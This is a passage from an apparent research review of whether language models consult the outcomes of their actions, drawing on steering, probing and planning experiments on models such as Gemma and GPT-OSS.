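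Steering could help test whether a model chose an action by consulting its outcome. Suppose researchers find a direction in the model's activity that represents apples as the result of choosing "left", and amplify it just before the choice. If the representation simply triggers "left", amplifying it should make "left" more likely whatever apples are worth. If the model takes the value of apples into account, "left" should become more likely when apples earn points and less likely when they lose points.

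### Experiments that come close

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. Their choices were consistent enough to predict new ones with 94% accuracy on average. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and technical incident reports for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won.

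Other models judged the texts without knowing which outcome was at stake. Texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Texts written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8%, so the models could write better and the judges could tell the difference.

The result shows that a ranking of outcomes does not necessarily affect what a model does. It doesn't show that models ignore outcomes when choosing between actions, because the models were not choosing between actions that led to different outcomes. They may also have already been writing as well as they normally do. Texts written for a harmful outcome won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts with no stated outcome, so the description of an outcome could affect quality. The models might have taken the harm into account, or the harmful wording might have triggered a weaker form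 of refusal.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied whether OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B needed to collect a key to reach a goal in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its unnecessary moves went towards the key.

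The model mostly adapted to the change, but it still pursued the key to some extent after the key had lost its use. This resembles a habit, although the researchers had not trained the model on the grid. The tendency may come from text and games in which keys are usually worth collecting. The model also reasoned in writing before each move, so the result doesn't show what it can do in a single forward pass.

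*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a maze experiment that uses steering in place of reward. Moving onto a "Gold" tile would bring a large positive steer and moving onto a "Mold" tile a large negative one, with no feedback in the text. The model would then move without steering, to test whether it had learned. A later stage would reverse the two steers, after which the model should seek Mold. But the model could learn new habits if it received the reversed steering as it moved, so a devaluation test would have to change the value of Gold outside the maze.

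### Information about paths not taken

To compare two actions, a model has to represent something about the one it rejects. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for such information in small transformers they trained on an artificial grammar and on path-finding. Each path-finding problem had two correct paths and a decoy. In a simplified example, 1 → 11 → 8 → 2 and 1 → 17 → 13 → 2 are both correct.

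Instead of training a probe to predict a label, the researchers compressed large blocks of internal activity into a small set of codes. They then measured the mutual information between two codes,

$$I(Z_A;Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if the codes are independent.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how much information the model's activity on the prompt carried about its state at each later token. On the grammar, this information had fallen to about a fifth of its initial level by ten tokens ahead. On path-finding it stayed high, and for paths of four nodes the prompt's activity carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. They suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. The lookahead therefore depended on the task, even with ordinary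 next-token training.

To look for alternatives, they took problems that the model had solved and compared the correct path it had not written with the decoy. The three paths had no intermediate nodes in common. A ratio above 1 means that the activity on the prompt contained more information about the unwritten correct path:

| Training | Path length | Problems solved | Unwritten correct path ÷ decoy |
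|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 4 nodes | 92% | 7.60 |
| Multi-token | 4 nodes | 88% | 6.29 |
| Next-token | 6 nodes | 60% | 1.45 |
| Multi-token | 6 nodes | 85% | 1.82 |

The models clearly distinguished the unwritten correct path from the decoy. But a network that searches backwards from the goal would find both correct paths without comparing them. The two paths were equally good, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model would choose the one with the better outcome. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not change the information to see whether the choice changed, and they caution that mutual information does not measure planning directly.

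### Before the Choice

Sion proposes separating three claims when interpreting findings like these: that a model contains information about a possible future (content), that it constructs or updates that information (processing), and that the information affects its choice (guidance). Evidence for one claim does not establish the others.

Sion lists three possible reasons why a probe can read an unchosen path from a model's activity. The model may have worked out the consequences of both actions. It may only have encoded relations in the environment, such as which nodes share an edge. Or the probe may have learned to reconstruct the path from other information, even though the model had not. More than one can be true at once.

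The framework has four kinds of experiment to narrow down the explanation:

| Question | Experiment | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Does the signal follow the alternative? | Change the unchosen path while keeping the choice the same | The signal depends on that path |
| Could a simpler method reconstruct it? | Compare the probe with ones that see only the prompt, the choice or the candidate answers | The tested shortcuts do not explain the signal |
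| Does the model compute the future? | Make the search harder and look for structured changes in the activity | The activity fits a particular kind of computation |
| Does the information guide the choice? | Change the representation of one future | The representation contributes to the choice |

The framework also requires researchers to define the future state they are looking for, measure the activity before the model answers, and check that the probe can find information known to be there.

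Sion applied the first two kinds of experiment to Google's Gemma-4-31B. The model read the rules of a small graph with two branches and chose branch A or B to reach the better reward. Sion then tested whether a probe could identify, from six candidates, the second state on the branch the model had rejected. The test used pairs of graphs that differed in the rejected branch, and a pair counted as a success only if the probe was right about both graphs. The probe succeeded in 2.0% of 293 pairs, close to the 2.8% expected from guessing. A classifier given only a few features of the text and the model's choice succeeded in 19.5%.

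The probe could not reliably identify even states that the prompt named. An improved probe, which used the model's own activity at each candidate's name, was right in 69% of pairs. But there were only two states at that depth, one on each branch, and a control that identified the chosen state and picked the other one was right in 82%. The improved probe therefore might not have detected any information about the rejected branch.

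In a third experiment, the rejected branch split into two paths, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Sion swapped the reward and the dead end while keeping the model's choice and its activity at the candidates' names unchanged. A probe that used only the choice and that activity would produce the same output for both versions, so it could be right at most half the time.

Sion first planned to count how often the probe was right in both versions, with 25% as chance. But a probe that has no relevant information and always gives opposite answers for the two versions would be right in both half the time. Sion therefore scored each graph separately, with 50% as chance. The new probe passed its checks, identifying the path that continued the chosen branch 75.6% of the time. For the rejected branch, it was right 52.1% of the time, not significantly above chance.

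When the changed rules came earlier in the prompt, so that the activity at the names could differ, the figure for the rejected branch rose to 70.3%. The model may therefore represent information about a rejected branch in some places but not others. It may also evaluate both branches but have little information left about the rejected one by the last token, where Sion measured its activity. The experiment did not test whether any of this information affected the choice.

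### What success or failure on a planning problem shows

A model that fails a planning problem may still consult outcomes on easier ones. Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure can reflect limited ability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour. The small transformer that Xu and colleagues trained could use the goal to choose an arm at depth three but not at depth four. Its failure at depth four shows how far it could search, but is not evidence about how it chose at depth three. In Blocksworld, a model could evaluate each choice correctly and still lose track of one block 300 steps later.

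When a model chooses the worse action, this is stronger evidence that it did not consult the outcomes in that problem if it demonstrably knows what each action leads to, rates the outcomes correctly and can combine the two in a similar problem. Leela came close to meeting these conditions in the chess puzzles where it rated the position after the winning move more highly but played another move.

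A correct plan is only weak evidence that a model consulted outcomes, because the model can follow a learned rule, such as putting every block on the table and then building the stack the prompt describes. A model following this rule would also change its plan when the goal changes, so changing the goal cannot show that a model compares outcomes.

A better test would change something the rule doesn't use. Researchers could deduct ten points for each move to the table and see whether the model starts moving blocks directly to their final places where it can. The model might have learned a rule for this too. But if a rule uses new links and new values to find the best action across many kinds of change, following it is a way of consulting outcomes.

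### Whether a planned word is a consulted outcome

In the accountant sentence, Hanna and Ameisen made "an" less likely by removing the representation of the later noun, "accountant", and more likely by amplifying it. In Sion's terms, this is evidence of guidance. It leaves open whether the model consults "accountant" as an outcome or the representation only triggers "an".

The representation can reasonably be called an outcome, because it stands for something that has not happened yet and the model's next word depends on it. Consulting an outcome also doesn't require comparing several. Someone who presses a switch to get light has acted for the sake of an outcome, even if they considered no others. Still, the rhyme experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku did find two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", and suppressing one led the model to write a line that suited the other.

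The first objection is that the link may run from outcome to action. *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming* (Watson, Wiers and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence that thinking of an outcome can activate the action that usually produces it. In one experiment, people who saw pictures of chocolate or cigarettes pressed the key that had earned the pictured item more often. In another, a shape that predicted chocolate milk made people favour the key for chocolate milk, although they had never seen the shape with the key. Some theories therefore add a second link, from the action to its outcome, to explain goal-directed behaviour fully.

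In the accountant circuit, a representation of "accountant" promotes "an", which resembles the link from outcome to action. But nobody has shown that the network represents what would follow "a", what would follow "an", and which is better. The same representation also promotes both the article and the noun, so the noun isn't a result of the article in the way that light is a result of pressing a switch. The two candidates in the rhyme experiment don't show such a comparison either, because the model could choose a word by how strongly the first line suggests it, without evaluating the lines that would lead to it.

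The evidence so far supports the view that a represented target controls the model's output, rather than just a habit tied to the preceding words, but it does not show that the model chooses between outcomes. Devaluing the target word would not be enough to show this either. If a prompt banned "accountant" and the model wrote "a bookkeeper", the ban might only have replaced one target with another.

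Changing the link between the noun and its article would be more informative. Researchers could describe a dialect in which "a" comes before vowels and "an" before consonants, and check that the model understands the rule. If the representation of "accountant" then promoted "a", the model would be using the new rule about which article leads to an acceptable phrase. If it still promoted "an", the model would be relying on the link learned in training.
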